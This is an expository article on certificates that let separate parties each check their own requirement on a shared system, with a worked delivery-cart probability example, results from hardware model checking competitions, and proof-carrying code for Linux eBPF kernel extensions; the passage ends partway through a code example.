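# Separate checkable certificates: letting each party verify its own requirement on a shared system

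## What a certificate is and what each party checks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than sample tests, to establish how a system behaves. It starts from a *model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a *requirement*, a formal statement that the system must satisfy in that model. One system often has to meet requirements from several people or organizations, each called a *party*. For example, a hospital that runs a delivery cart may have a security office that wants the cart to stay out of a certain room, a logistics desk that wants every trip to end soon, and an insurer that wants few crashes. The symbol φ_i denotes the requirement of party i.

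The parties can all rely on a central verifier, where one operator runs a large verification program and announces that every requirement holds. This is easy to organise, but a bug in the program or a dishonest operator misleads all the parties at once, and none of them has a way to notice. Alternatively, each party can receive a *certificate* for its own requirement, which is data that lets it confirm the result without repeating the search for a proof. The party runs a small program, the *checker*, that accepts or rejects the certificate. The parties then don't need to trust the *prover*, the program or person that found the proof and produced the certificate.

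To see why the work splits so cleanly, fix one model M and one *policy* π, the rule by which the system chooses its actions in each state. M is often a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the policy picks an action and chance then picks the next state with known probabilities. Once M and π are fixed, each φ_i is simply true or false of the pair, and

(M, π) satisfies φ_1 and φ_2 and … and φ_n exactly when (M, π) satisfies φ_i for every i.

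This follows from the meaning of "and", and it lets each party check its own φ_i and ignore the rest. All parties must check the same policy, because if one policy keeps the cart out of the room and another delivers on time, there may be no policy that does both. Some demands also can't be split into separate requirements. If 95% of trips are quick and 95% are free of crashes, only 90% are guaranteed to be both, so a party that wants 95% of trips to be both has to state that as a separate requirement.

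### Finding a proof and checking one

The general notion of a certificate comes from algorithm design. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) define a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness w, an easily checked proof that y is correct for x. The checker reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

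Their opening example is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The question is whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so its user can't tell whether the answer is right. If a certifying program answers yes, it also outputs the colouring, and the checker looks at each line once to see that its ends differ. If it answers no, it outputs a closed path with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. Colours would have to alternate along the path, so an odd number of steps would require the starting point to have both colours. The checker confirms that the lines exist in the graph, that the path closes and that its length is odd.

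The program finds such a path with little extra work. It colours one point, gives its neighbours the opposite colour, and continues this way, recording which neighbour each point got its colour from. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program traces both points back to the start. The lengths of the two trails are both even or both odd, so together with that line they form an odd loop.

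The user needs to know only that an odd loop rules out a colouring. The much harder theorem, that every uncolourable graph contains an odd loop, matters to whoever designs the prover.

McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in certificates to a bug in LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Näher developed. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that tests whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had said could not be drawn this way, together with such a drawing. The published algorithm was correct, but the implementation was wrong. They then made the program justify its answers. LEDA's planarity module has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. The module for finding the largest possible pairing of neighbouring points has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

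The gap between finding and checking can be far wider than that. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, as Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems*, but a program of about 300 lines of Python can check any proof in the Metamath system in time proportional to the proof's length. AI-generated proofs show the same asymmetry. *The Mathocalypse*, by Scott Aaronson, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximation, with a formal version for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks each step.

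A checker must be sound, meaning that if it accepts (x, y, w), then y is correct for x. Namjoshi and Zuck, who give the formal definition in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, treat all other properties as desirable but not essential. One of these is completeness, which means that every correct answer has a certificate. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Namjoshi and Zuck also describe a case where checking a certificate is routine but finding one is impossible in general. The certificate that a program halts is a number of steps within which it does so, and the checker runs the program for that many steps to see whether it halts. No algorithm can compute such a number for every halting program and also recognise the programs that never halt.

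Emitting certificates can also take much less work than proving a program correct once and for all. Namjoshi and Zuck compare the two approaches on the same kind of compiler transformation, about 1,000 lines long. The proof took some 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year. Making the transformation emit a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks.

A log of everything the verifier did is not a useful certificate, because anyone who draws a conclusion from it must first establish that the verifier's method was right, and the certificate was meant to remove the need for that trust. A certificate that is easy to check is also not always short. McConnell and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no problem with short, quickly checkable certificates for both answers belongs to the class NP ∩ coNP. Many verification problems probably lie outside that class,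 and those problems lack such certificates for at least one answer. A certificate that lists states one by one, for example, can grow exponentially, since a system of m parts with two states each can have 2^m states.

For a verification task, the input x is the triple (M, π, φ_i), the output y is the verdict that φ_i holds, and the program whose output needs checking is the verifier. The certificate therefore applies to a single run of the verifier, but the verdict of that run covers everything the cart can do in the model.

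### Why AI safety researchers want certificates

Certificates entered AI safety with proposals to deploy powerful AI systems only with a proof about their effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier issues an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They grade verifiers from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof concise enough for people to read. They argue that level 9 is enough for a formal proof because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so people need to understand the checker but don't need to read the proof.

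Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that parties with little trust in each other can still coordinate on one solution, because anyone can audit the specification and check the certificate. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which became possible largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. The comparison is a little generous, since treaty inspectors look at physical sites, while a certificate by itself concerns only a model of the site.

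Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, grew from the same idea. Its founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*, argues for certificates on the grounds that black-box AI systems can do the hard work of searching for proofs without reducing confidence in them, because a checker simple enough to be formally verified confirms the proofs. Teams of people have to audit the mathematical models, since everything else takes them as ground truth.

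The programme has since changed course. In its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that international agreement to deploy AI only behind such a proof-checking "gatekeeper" has become less likely to come in time, and that £18 million has moved from training AI models to building verification tools. The programme kept certificates because they take much less work to check than to find. Ammann also warns that organisations receiving a proof from another need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

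### A delivery cart and three parties

The hospital cart model is small enough that every check can be done by hand. The cart starts at the dock D and always moves to the corridor C. From C it reaches the ward W with probability 0.9, crashes (state X) with probability 0.02, and returns to the dock with probability 0.08. The trip ends at W or X. The model also contains a restricted room R, from which the cart would crash or return to the dock with probability 0.5 each. The cart never enters R under the current policy.

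Each party receives its own certificate:

| State | Next state | Party 1: in the set? | Party 2: value | Party 3: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, dock (start) | C | yes | 3 | 0.025 |
| C, corridor | W 0.9, X 0.02, D 0.08 | yes | 2 | 0.025 |
| W, ward | trip over | yes | 0 | 0 |
| X, crash | trip over | yes | 0 | 1 |
| R, restricted room | X 0.5, D 0.5 | no | none | 0.5125 |

Party 1, the security office, requires that the cart never enter R. Its certificate is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains every start state and no forbidden state, and that no step leaves. The set here is {D, C, W, X}. It contains the start state D and does not contain R. The only step from D leads to C, the steps from C lead to W, X and D, and W and X have no further steps, so no step leaves the set. This check covers trips of any length, because the cart starts in the set and no step can take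 it out. The smaller set {D, C, W} would fail, even though all three states are harmless, because a cart in C can step to X.

Party 2, the logistics desk, requires that trips end, after at most 3 steps on average. The classical way to prove that a process ends is to find a *ranking function*, which gives each state a non-negative whole number that falls at every possible step. The number cannot fall forever, so the process must stop. If the cart never went back from the corridor, D=2, C=1, W=X=0 would work. With the retry loop, no ranking function exists, because D's number would have to be larger than C's for the step from D to C and smaller for the step back. This is correct, since a ranking function would prove that *every* run ends, and the cart could go back and forth between dock and corridor forever. That endless run has probability zero, because the probability of k retries in a row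 is 0.08^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

What Party 2 can use is a number that falls on average. For each state where the trip is still going on, its value must be at least 1 (for the step about to happen) plus the average value of the next state:

- D: 1 + 2 = 3, and the value of D is 3.
- C: 1 + 0.9·0 + 0.02·0 + 0.08·3 = 1.24, and the value of C is 2.

Both inequalities hold. When the cart goes back to the dock, its value rises from 2 to 3, which is not allowed for a ranking function, but the average value over all three outcomes is only 0.24. Chaining the inequalities together shows that, after any number of steps, the average number of steps so far plus the average remaining value is at most the starting value, 3. The remaining value is never negative, so the average length of a trip is at most 3, and a trip with a finite average length ends with probability 1. Party 2 doesn't need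 to calculate the exact average, which is 2/0.92, or about 2.17.

The table gives Party 2 no value for R, so Party 2's checker must also confirm that the states with values form a closed set containing the start, which amounts to repeating Party 1's check. The prover can make this extra check unnecessary by adding R = 2.5, which satisfies 1 + 0.5·0 + 0.5·3 = 2.5, so that every state has a value.

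Party 3, the insurer, requires that the probability of a crash be at most 0.025. Its certificate is a *bound witness*: a number for each state, satisfying one local inequality per state, that proves a limit on a probability or an expected cost. (Party 2's values are a bound witness too, with a cost of one per step.) For a crash probability, no value may be negative, X must have a value of at least 1, and every state where the trip continues must have a value at least as large as the average value of the next state:

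- D: the next state is C, with value 0.025, and D has 0.025.
- C: 0.9·0 + 0.02·1 + 0.08·0.025 = 0.022, and C has 0.025.
- R: 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.025 = 0.5125, and R has 0.5125.

W has value 0, X has value 1, and the start state D has a value of at most the permitted 0.025. The check works because the expected next value along a trip is never above the current one, which makes the value a *supermartingale*. So after any number of steps, the average value is still at most 0.025. The chance that the cart has crashed by then cannot exceed that average, because a crashed cart contributes 1 and every other cart contributes at least 0.

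The exact crash probability is 0.02/0.92, about 0.0217, so the witness leaves some slack. A prover who forgot the retries might claim a limit of 0.02 and set D=C=0.02. The corridor line then gives 0.02 + 0.08·0.02 = 0.0216, which is more than 0.02, so the checker rejects the claim. No other values would make a false limit pass, because values that satisfy every inequality are never below the true probabilities.

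### What each party still trusts

An accepted certificate means what the party thinks it means only if the model, the identity of the policy, the formal requirement and the checker are all right. These four things form the party's *trusted base*. The prover is not part of it. McConnell and colleagues note that if someone tampers with a certifying program and its output still passes the check, the user still has a correct answer.

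The certificate depends most on the model. If the true chance of a crash in the corridor were 0.03, with the chance of a safe arrival reduced by the same amount, the cart would crash on about 3.3% of trips. The insurer's checker would still accept the certificate, because it computes with the model's 0.02. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the effect of model error. Suppose that a policy provably meets a requirement over n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the requirement should hold in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 0.99 over ten steps but only 0.37 over a thousand. They recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model no longer fits, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

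The certificates above are for a cart that always goes from the dock to the corridor. Suppose the hospital installs a different policy, which takes a short cut through R on one departure in ten. The security office's requirement now fails, and the crash probability rises to about 0.077, three times the insurer's limit. The logistics desk's requirement still holds, because trips take only about 2.3 steps on average. But all three old certificates are invalid for the new policy, so the logistics desk would have to ask for a new one, such as D=3, C=1.5, R=2.5 and W=X=0. A rejected certificate therefore doesn't prove that the requirement fails.

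This is the danger Ammann has in mind, and a party guards against it by making sure that the policy in the cart is the one the party checked. The parties can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone must still make sure that the cart runs that file.

A checker also cannot detect that a party has asked for the wrong thing. In the cart model, X stands for a crash that ends the trip, so a cart that scrapes a bed and then rolls on to the ward counts as a safe arrival. If the insurer pays for damage to beds, its formal requirement does not capture what it wants. Richer requirements leave more room for such gaps. In Dalrymple's example of a specification, an AI controller may have at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. What this guarantees depends on how the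 model defines "harmed".

The checker is the easiest part of the base to make reliable, because it is short. But two of the insurer's three inequalities hold with exact equality, so a checker that rounds decimals might reject a good certificate or accept a slightly bad one. Exact fractions are safer. A party can also run several independent checkers on one certificate. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends this for high-risk cases and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones. It also lists assumptions that remain even after its strictest procedure, including that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the person who wrote down the theorem made no mistake.

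Because of the last of these assumptions, the checker must build the inequalities itself from the party's own copies of M, π and φ_i, and take from the certificate only the numbers to put into them. Suppose the insurer's certificate file also listed the inequalities to test. A prover could write 0.25 in place of 0.025, or leave out the line for the corridor, and the insurer's program would correctly report that every inequality in the file holds, even though these were not the inequalities the insurer needed to check. McConnell and colleagues give the same advice for ordinary programs. A checker for a sorting program must confirm that the output is in order and also compare it with a private copy of the input, which the program had no chance to alter.

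Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package registry, describes a tool that enforces the rule for Lean proofs. The party writes a file with the theorem it wants proved, and the prover supplies a second file with the theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the prover's file in an isolated environment and accepts it only if the theorem statement matches the party's, including the definitions it uses. The party must not compile the prover's file beforehand, since hostile code in it could change the party's theorem statement.

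The same page describes the risk of letting the prover fill in part of the statement. A challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. The solver could write the Riemann hypothesis itself in the blank, which would make the equivalence trivial. An insurer that let the prover define "crash" would be open to the same trick.

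## Hardware model checking: one inductive invariant per property

The security office's certificate for the hospital cart lists the allowed states one by one. Most digital circuits have too many states for that, because every *latch*, a part that stores one bit, doubles the number of possible states. Their certificates have to describe the set of states with a formula instead, and the checker has to reason about that formula. Engineers have tried this on a large scale in hardware model checking, the automatic search for a proof that a circuit design never does something forbidden.

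A *model checker* takes a circuit and a requirement, called a property in this field, and decides whether the circuit can ever violate it. At each step, the outside world sets the circuit's inputs, and a network of AND gates and negations computes the next value of every latch. There are no probabilities, and a proof must cover every possible sequence of inputs.

### Why the competition made certificates mandatory

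The Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC) has compared model checkers since 2007, but before 2024 entrants did not have to justify the answer "safe". This is uncomfortable because, as *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (Froleyks, Yu et al., 2024) notes, a model checker may run for days across hundreds of threads and return a single bit of information. Researchers have tried proving the model checker itself correct, but such tools often scale badly, and changing one technique tends to mean verifying the whole tool again.

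A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, and the main track of the SAT competition has required proofs since 2016. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) write in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* that the certified track follows that success story. In 2024 the organisers made certificates compulsory in the bit-level track, where circuits consist of single bits and gates. This excluded ABC, the tool that had dominated the track since 2008, because it does not produce certificates for safe circuits. The competition still drew nine participants, up from three in 2020. Participants told the organisers that writing a correct model checking algorithm took far more effort than producing the certificates.

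The HWMCC organisers split any submitted benchmark that has several safety properties into separate benchmarks with one property each (HWMCC 2024 results page). Each certificate therefore covers one requirement, as it would if every property belonged to a different party.

### Strengthening a true property

For example, a counter with three latches stores a number from 0 to 7 in binary. It starts at 0, adds 2 when its one input is 1, and keeps its value when the input is 0. Adding 2 takes it from 6 back to 0, and would take it from 7 to 1. One party requires that the counter never show 5.

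The requirement holds because the counter starts at an even number and adding 2 keeps it even. But "every number except 5" is not an inductive invariant. It includes 3, which the counter never reaches, and a step from 3 leads to 5.

The remedy is to *strengthen* the property, which means proving more than the party asked for. The set {0, 2, 4, 6} contains the start state, no step leaves it, and 5 is not in it. As a formula, the set is the condition that one latch, the lowest bit, is 0.

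Finding such a fact is the hard part. IC3, the main algorithm in the tool that won in 2024, works backwards from the violation (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*). In the counter, it would find that 3 leads to 5 and would then try to show that the counter cannot reach 3. In binary, 3 is 011, and IC3 drops bits from this description to exclude more states at once. Without the first two bits, the description covers every odd number, and IC3 can exclude them all because no step leads from an even number to an odd one.

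Seufert and Scholl (2026) give an example from chip design in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*. Engineers often move latches across gates to make a circuit smaller or faster, and then need a proof that the revised circuit still produces the same output. In their example, signals pass through two stages of latches. The claim that the last stages of the two circuits agree is true but not inductive, because if the earlier stages differed, the outputs would differ one step later. Adding the claim that the earlier stages also agree makes the pair inductive.

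Seufert and Scholl also explain how much a proposed invariant helps. Checking whether one of these invariants is inductive is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Deciding from scratch whether two circuits are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, which researchers expect to be harder. The party still needs a SAT solver to check the invariant and can't simply go through a table line by line, as the insurer did for the cart.

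### The witness circuit and its six checks

When a circuit violates its property, the certificate is a list of inputs that leads to the violation, and the checker simulates the circuit on those inputs. For example, the inputs 1 and 1 are a certificate that the requirement "the counter never shows 4" is false, since they take the counter from 0 to 2 to 4.

When the property holds, the certificate is a *witness circuit*, a second circuit with its own latches, starting values, step rules and property. It usually shares some latches with the original. For the counter, the witness circuit W needs only the lowest latch, which starts at 0 and keeps its value at every step. W's property is that this latch is 0.

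The competition's checker, Certifaiger, turns five conditions on W and the original circuit M into formulas, and a SAT solver looks for an assignment that breaks any of them. The conditions come from Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*:

| Check | Condition | In the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | If the shared latches start correctly for M, they start correctly for W | The lowest bit starts at 0 in both |
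| Transition | If the shared latches take a legal step in M, that step is legal in W | The lowest bit stays the same in both |
| Property | Every state that is good in W is good in M | A number whose lowest bit is 0 is not 5 |
| Base | Every starting state of W is good in W | The latch starts at 0 |
| Step | Every step of W from a good state leads to a good state | The latch stays at 0 |

Circuits can also carry constraints, which limit the states that count. All five checks take them into account.

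A proof by contradiction shows that these checks are enough. Suppose M had a run that ended in a bad state. By Reset, W has a matching starting state, and by Transition it can match every later step. By Property, a state that is bad in M is also bad in W, so W's run would end in a bad state too. But Base and Step establish that W's property is an inductive invariant, so no such run exists.

If a prover skipped the strengthening and submitted the counter itself as the witness, with the original property, the Step check would fail because the solver would find the step from 3 to 5.

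The sixth check looks for loops among the rules that set latches' starting values, since the file format lets one latch's starting value depend on those of others. Suppose a witness circuit had two new latches, a and b, where a starts equal to b and b starts as the opposite of a. No starting values satisfy both rules, so the witness has no runs. If its property were "false", it would pass the other five checks for any circuit, safe or not. The first two would have no shared latches to compare, and the other three would hold because nothing satisfies their assumptions. Yu, Froleyks and colleagues (2022) call rules without loops *stratified* in *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* and show that the test takes only polynomial time.

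Tools that don't use IC3 can produce witness circuits too. k-induction, an older method, looks at several steps in a row. Suppose the counter never waits. Its odd values then cycle through 1, 3, 5 and 7, so any four odd values in a row include 5. If the last four values did not include 5, they were even, and so is the next one. Yu and colleagues turn such an argument into an ordinary invariant by building a witness circuit that remembers the last k states. For the counter, this circuit needs 16 latches (four copies of the counter's three latches, plus four marker bits), compared with one in the IC3 certificate.

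Because the checker compares W with the original circuit, the tool can transform the circuit in any way while searching for a proof. rIC3 uses the excluded ABC to simplify circuits before the main search, and nobody has to trust ABC to simplify them correctly.

### What the certificates cost

Froleyks and colleagues measured the overhead on all 319 bit-level benchmarks of the 2024 competition. Each tool ran alone on a 16-core machine for up to an hour per benchmark, and the checker ran for up to ten hours per certificate.

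They counted size in gates, including inputs and latches. The geometric mean of the ratio between a witness circuit's size and that of the circuit it certified was 1.74, and more than 80% of witness circuits were less than twice as large. The averages for individual tools ranged from 1.22 to 2.62. Some witness circuits were much smaller than the originals, which became possible when *Certifying Phase Abstraction* revised the format. Earlier versions required the witness to contain the whole original circuit, but it can now leave out latches that don't affect the property, like the upper two in the counter.

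A certificate's size was only a weak guide to how long it took to check. The largest had over 7 million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000, but its check finished within 900 seconds, 30% faster than the search for the proof. Two other certificates were 20% smaller than their circuits but were among the slowest to check.

rIC3 won with 248 benchmarks solved. Checking all its answers added 34% to its running time, or just under a minute per answer on average. That figure compares clock time. rIC3 runs 16 threads in parallel, while the checks used less than one core on average, so the gap in processor time is much wider. Nearly all the checking time went into witness circuits, since simulating the lists of inputs accounted for only 2% of it.

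In six cases, proving and checking together overran the one-hour limit by more than 5%. In five of them, another tool's witness circuit for the same benchmark passed the check in under 100 seconds. A party with a certificate that is slow to check may therefore do better to ask for a different one than to buy a faster computer.

Froleyks and colleagues found that producing certificates caused no measurable slowdown. On older hardware, rIC3, the best tool, solved 243 of the 319 benchmarks within an hour, and 242 when each answer's certificate also had to pass within that hour. The 2020 version of ABC, without certificates, solved 227. The comparison with ABC doesn't isolate the effect of certificates, because rIC3 is also newer and has better algorithms.

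The checker also found errors in 44 of the 1,536 certificates that tools produced in 2024, all from four tools. A tool can give a right answer with a wrong certificate, but 20 of the 44 were lists of inputs from one tool, supercar, and eight of those were supposed violations on circuits that other tools had proved safe. Before the competition, the organisers had tested every entrant on large numbers of random circuits, and at first every tool produced invalid certificates. The organisers sent the developers small failing examples, and most tools then passed thousands of these tests.

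*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, the results slides by Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), reports about 900 hours of solving and 33 hours of checking for the two bit-level tracks together. The 900 hours include attempts that ended without an answer, so the resulting overhead of about 4% is not directly comparable with the 34% figure. Counted the same way, the 2024 winner's overhead was about 5%, roughly in line with 2025. Of 992 witness circuits, 9 were incorrect, as were 23 of 833 lists of inputs.

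The organisers also ran an old version of ABC outside the contest in 2025. It solved 255 of the 330 safety benchmarks, level with supercar and behind only two other tools. It gave no certificates for the 167 circuits it declared safe, and eight of its lists of inputs were invalid, so only 80 of its answers counted. The other answers may well all be right, but a party would have to take them on trust.

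The 2025 competition brought back a track for *liveness* properties, which require that something eventually happens. The logistics desk's demand that every trip end is one such property. Tools had to supply a run showing the failure when a property failed, but a certificate was optional when it held. The winner, nuXmv, solved 220 of 264 benchmarks, reporting that the property holds in 113 of them. Froleyks and colleagues call producing certificates for liveness an open research challenge, and Biere and colleagues write that future editions may require them.

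The 2025 slides give no year for the next competition, but they include a plan to make certificates compulsory for circuits described in whole words of bits. So far, entrants must justify only "unsafe" answers for these circuits. FMCAD hosted the 2024 and 2025 competitions and met again in September 2026, but the *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) list no competition.

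### What this means for n parties

Suppose ten parties each have one safety requirement for a design with a million gates. At the 2024 average, their certificates would total about 17 million gates, so each party would need to store a certificate nearly twice the size of the design, plus its own copy of the design. The average is geometric, so it gives little weight to rare, very large certificates like the one with 7 million gates, and a single one of these could be larger than all the others combined. A party whose requirement concerns a small part of the design may get a very small certificate, like the one-latch witness for the counter. A second party that forbids 7 could use the same witness.

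Each party checks only its own certificate. The prover's work grows with the number of requirements, unless it reuses results from one proof in the next.

The competition has included several designs with more than one property. Froleyks and colleagues name two families with such cases, appnote with 52 benchmarks and x-epic with 13, but they give average sizes by tool and not by design. Some timings for single properties do exist. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025), in *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking*, submitted 20 of the hardest checks from 2024 as test problems for SAT solvers. Judging by the benchmark names, the list includes these pairs of properties on the same design:

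| Design | Property | rIC3 finds the proof | MiniSat does the Transition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-epic a19 | p15 | 0.64 s | over 10 hours |
| x-epic a19 | p16 | 13.89 s | over 10 hours |
| veer | p15 | 8.86 s | over 10 hours |
| veer | p28 | 23.90 s | 9.4 hours |
| axi | p23 | 9.88 s | 9.7 hours |
| axi | p06 | 35.16 s | 9.3 hours |

With MiniSat, an older and simpler SAT solver, checking these certificates took hundreds or thousands of times longer than finding them, whereas a certificate should be faster to check than to find. One likely reason is that IC3 sends its solver many small queries, which typically take milliseconds each, while checking the certificate requires one large query without the intermediate answers. The competition used a modern solver, Kissat, which checked all 1,492 valid certificates within the ten-hour limit. The pairs also show that solving time can differ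 widely between two properties of one design. rIC3 needed over 20 times as long for p16 of the x-epic design as for p15, and p16 was also the only one of the six with a second check, Step, on the list of hard problems.

### What the checker trusts

Certifaiger builds its formulas from the original circuit, so a prover can't change what is checked. But a certificate passes when Kissat reports that no assignment breaks any of the five conditions, so a wrong report would let a bad certificate through. Kissat is a large, heavily optimised program, which makes it harder to trust than a checker of a few hundred lines. If all n parties use it, one bug could mislead them all, as a bug in a central verifier would. They could use different solvers, but the MiniSat timings show that not every solver is fast enough.

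SAT solvers can justify their answers too. They work on formulas made of *clauses*, which are lists of alternatives such as "x is true or y is false". A proof that no assignment satisfies the formula is a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A checker usually tests each new clause by assuming it is false and following the forced consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

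The Step check for the counter gives a very short proof. Let x be the lowest bit now and y the lowest bit after one step. The check fails only if x is 0, y equals x, and y is 1. But if y is 1, x must also be 1, which contradicts x being 0. Following the forced values is enough to reach this contradiction, so the proof consists of the empty clause alone. Proofs for real circuits are much longer. DRAT, the format that became standard in the SAT competition, also lets a solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable.

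Small programs can check such proofs, and researchers have formally verified some of these checkers. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues (2024) write in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* that users can therefore trust the solver's results completely. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* page lists two verified checkers, cake_lpr and GRAT. A prover could run Kissat itself and attach five SAT proofs to the witness circuit. Each party would build the five formulas from its own copy of the design and run a verified checker on the proofs. Because Kissat would then be part of the prover, a bug in it could cause a missing or rejected certificate but not a false acceptance.

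A benchmark for AI agents already does this for a simpler question. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes a task in which the agent must submit a DRAT proof that a circuit cannot reach a bad state within a fixed number of steps. Unlike a witness circuit, this proof does not cover later steps. The task description lists what an accepted proof still depends on: the program that reads the circuit file, the program that turns it into a formula, the cryptographic fingerprints that tie the files together, and the DRAT checker.

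The drawback is that the proofs can be very long. In 2014, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* page, a few runs produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, which was the storage limit. A party that insists on SAT proofs may therefore have to handle a very large certificate instead of a compact one, in return for trusting a small checker instead of a large solver. The part of Certifaiger that reads the circuits, looks for loops and writes the formulas would still need verifying. Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified certificate checker as a future goal.

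## Linux kernel extensions: the kernel checks a proof before it runs the code

The kernel is the core program of an operating system, and code that runs inside it can read or overwrite almost anything on the machine. Since 2014 Linux has let users load their own small programs into the kernel in a format called eBPF. The kernel runs these programs when an event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies such as Meta and Google run tens of them on their production servers.

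The machine's operator requires every program to stay within the memory it may use, to finish, and to release any lock or other kernel resource it takes. The program's author cares whether it does its job, such as counting packets correctly, and can check that separately. The kernel enforces the operator's requirement by running only programs that have passed a check.

### Code that arrives with its proof

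George Necula and Peter Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) describes a way to do this with certificates, called *proof-carrying code*. The consumer of the code, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy that defines what a program may do. The producer writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy and attaches the proof. The consumer uses the program and the policy to work out what must be proved, and checks that the attached proof establishes it. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets to pass on. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and happened only once, when the kernel loaded the filter. The filter then ran without the delay of further safety checks.

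As with other certificates, tampering does no harm, because a changed program that still passes the check is also safe. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, presents eBPF tools that build on Necula's work. It compares cheating such a checker to editing a proof of 0 = 0 into a proof of 0 = 1.

The kernel checks the same copy of the program that it is about to run, while the parties at the hospital had to make sure that the policy in the cart was the one they had checked. The kernel's model is also closer to reality than theirs, because it mostly describes what each eBPF instruction does, and the kernel itself implements those instructions. But after the check, the kernel usually translates the program into the processor's own instructions, and a bug in that translation could still make a proven program unsafe.

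### Why the built-in verifier rejects safe programs

The Linux kernel contains a *verifier* that analyses each program and has to find the proof of safety as well as check it, so Linux doesn't use proof-carrying code. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, notes the advantage that the kernel doesn't need to trust the compiler or any other outside program. The disadvantage is that the kernel has to do a complicated analysis under strict limits on time and memory.

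The verifier follows the paths a program can take. For each register, a slot that holds one number, it records a range of possible values and which bits are certain. These records are approximate and can omit the fact that makes a program safe. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) give a small example in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*. A program copies register r2 into r1, exits if r1 is 8 or more, and otherwise writes to position r2 of an 8-byte array. The write is safe because r1 and r2 are equal. But the verifier narrowed only the range of r1, so it rejected the program because r2 could still be any number according to its records. The kernel's developers fixed this by making the verifier track which registers are equal.

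Each such fix adds code, and a bug in that code can let an unsafe program through. A bug published in 2018 made the verifier miscalculate a right shift. In one example, a program put 2 in a register and shifted it left 31 places, which gave 2^32. The next instruction kept only the lowest 32 bits, which were all 0, and shifted them right 31 places, so the register held 0. The verifier shifted first and then kept the lowest 32 bits, so it recorded 2. The program then subtracted 2 and used the result as a position in an array. The verifier calculated position 0, but the program wrote to position −2, outside the array.

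In 2021 the verifier had about 10,000 lines of code, and Nelson and colleagues counted ten published security flaws in it that year. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) found 13 bugs by cross-checking the verifier against a separate test of what it should accept. Some let an attacker gain privileges or leak information.

False rejections mostly waste developers' time, as they rewrite safe code or switch off compiler optimisations until the verifier accepts the result. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied 235 reproduced rejections in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* and concluded that the error messages offer limited help, because they show where verification stopped and not where the program lost the proof the verifier required. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds merged new error reports for Linux 7.3 that include the events leading up to a failure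 (*History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* (2026)).

### A proof only when the verifier gets stuck

Sun and Su, in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, suggested a compromise in 2024. The kernel keeps its verifier and demands a proof only when the analysis gets stuck, and only of the fact it needs to continue. They developed this into the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which they presented at the SOSP conference in 2025. Sun's *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf* (2025), the cover letter to a set of patches sent to the kernel's developers that November, includes this example, simplified here:

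```
w1 = a random 32-bit number
w1 = w1 shifted right 31 places, copying the sign bit
w1 = w1 AND -134
if w1 > -1, exit
if w1 is not -136, exit
read r2        (a register the program never set)
```

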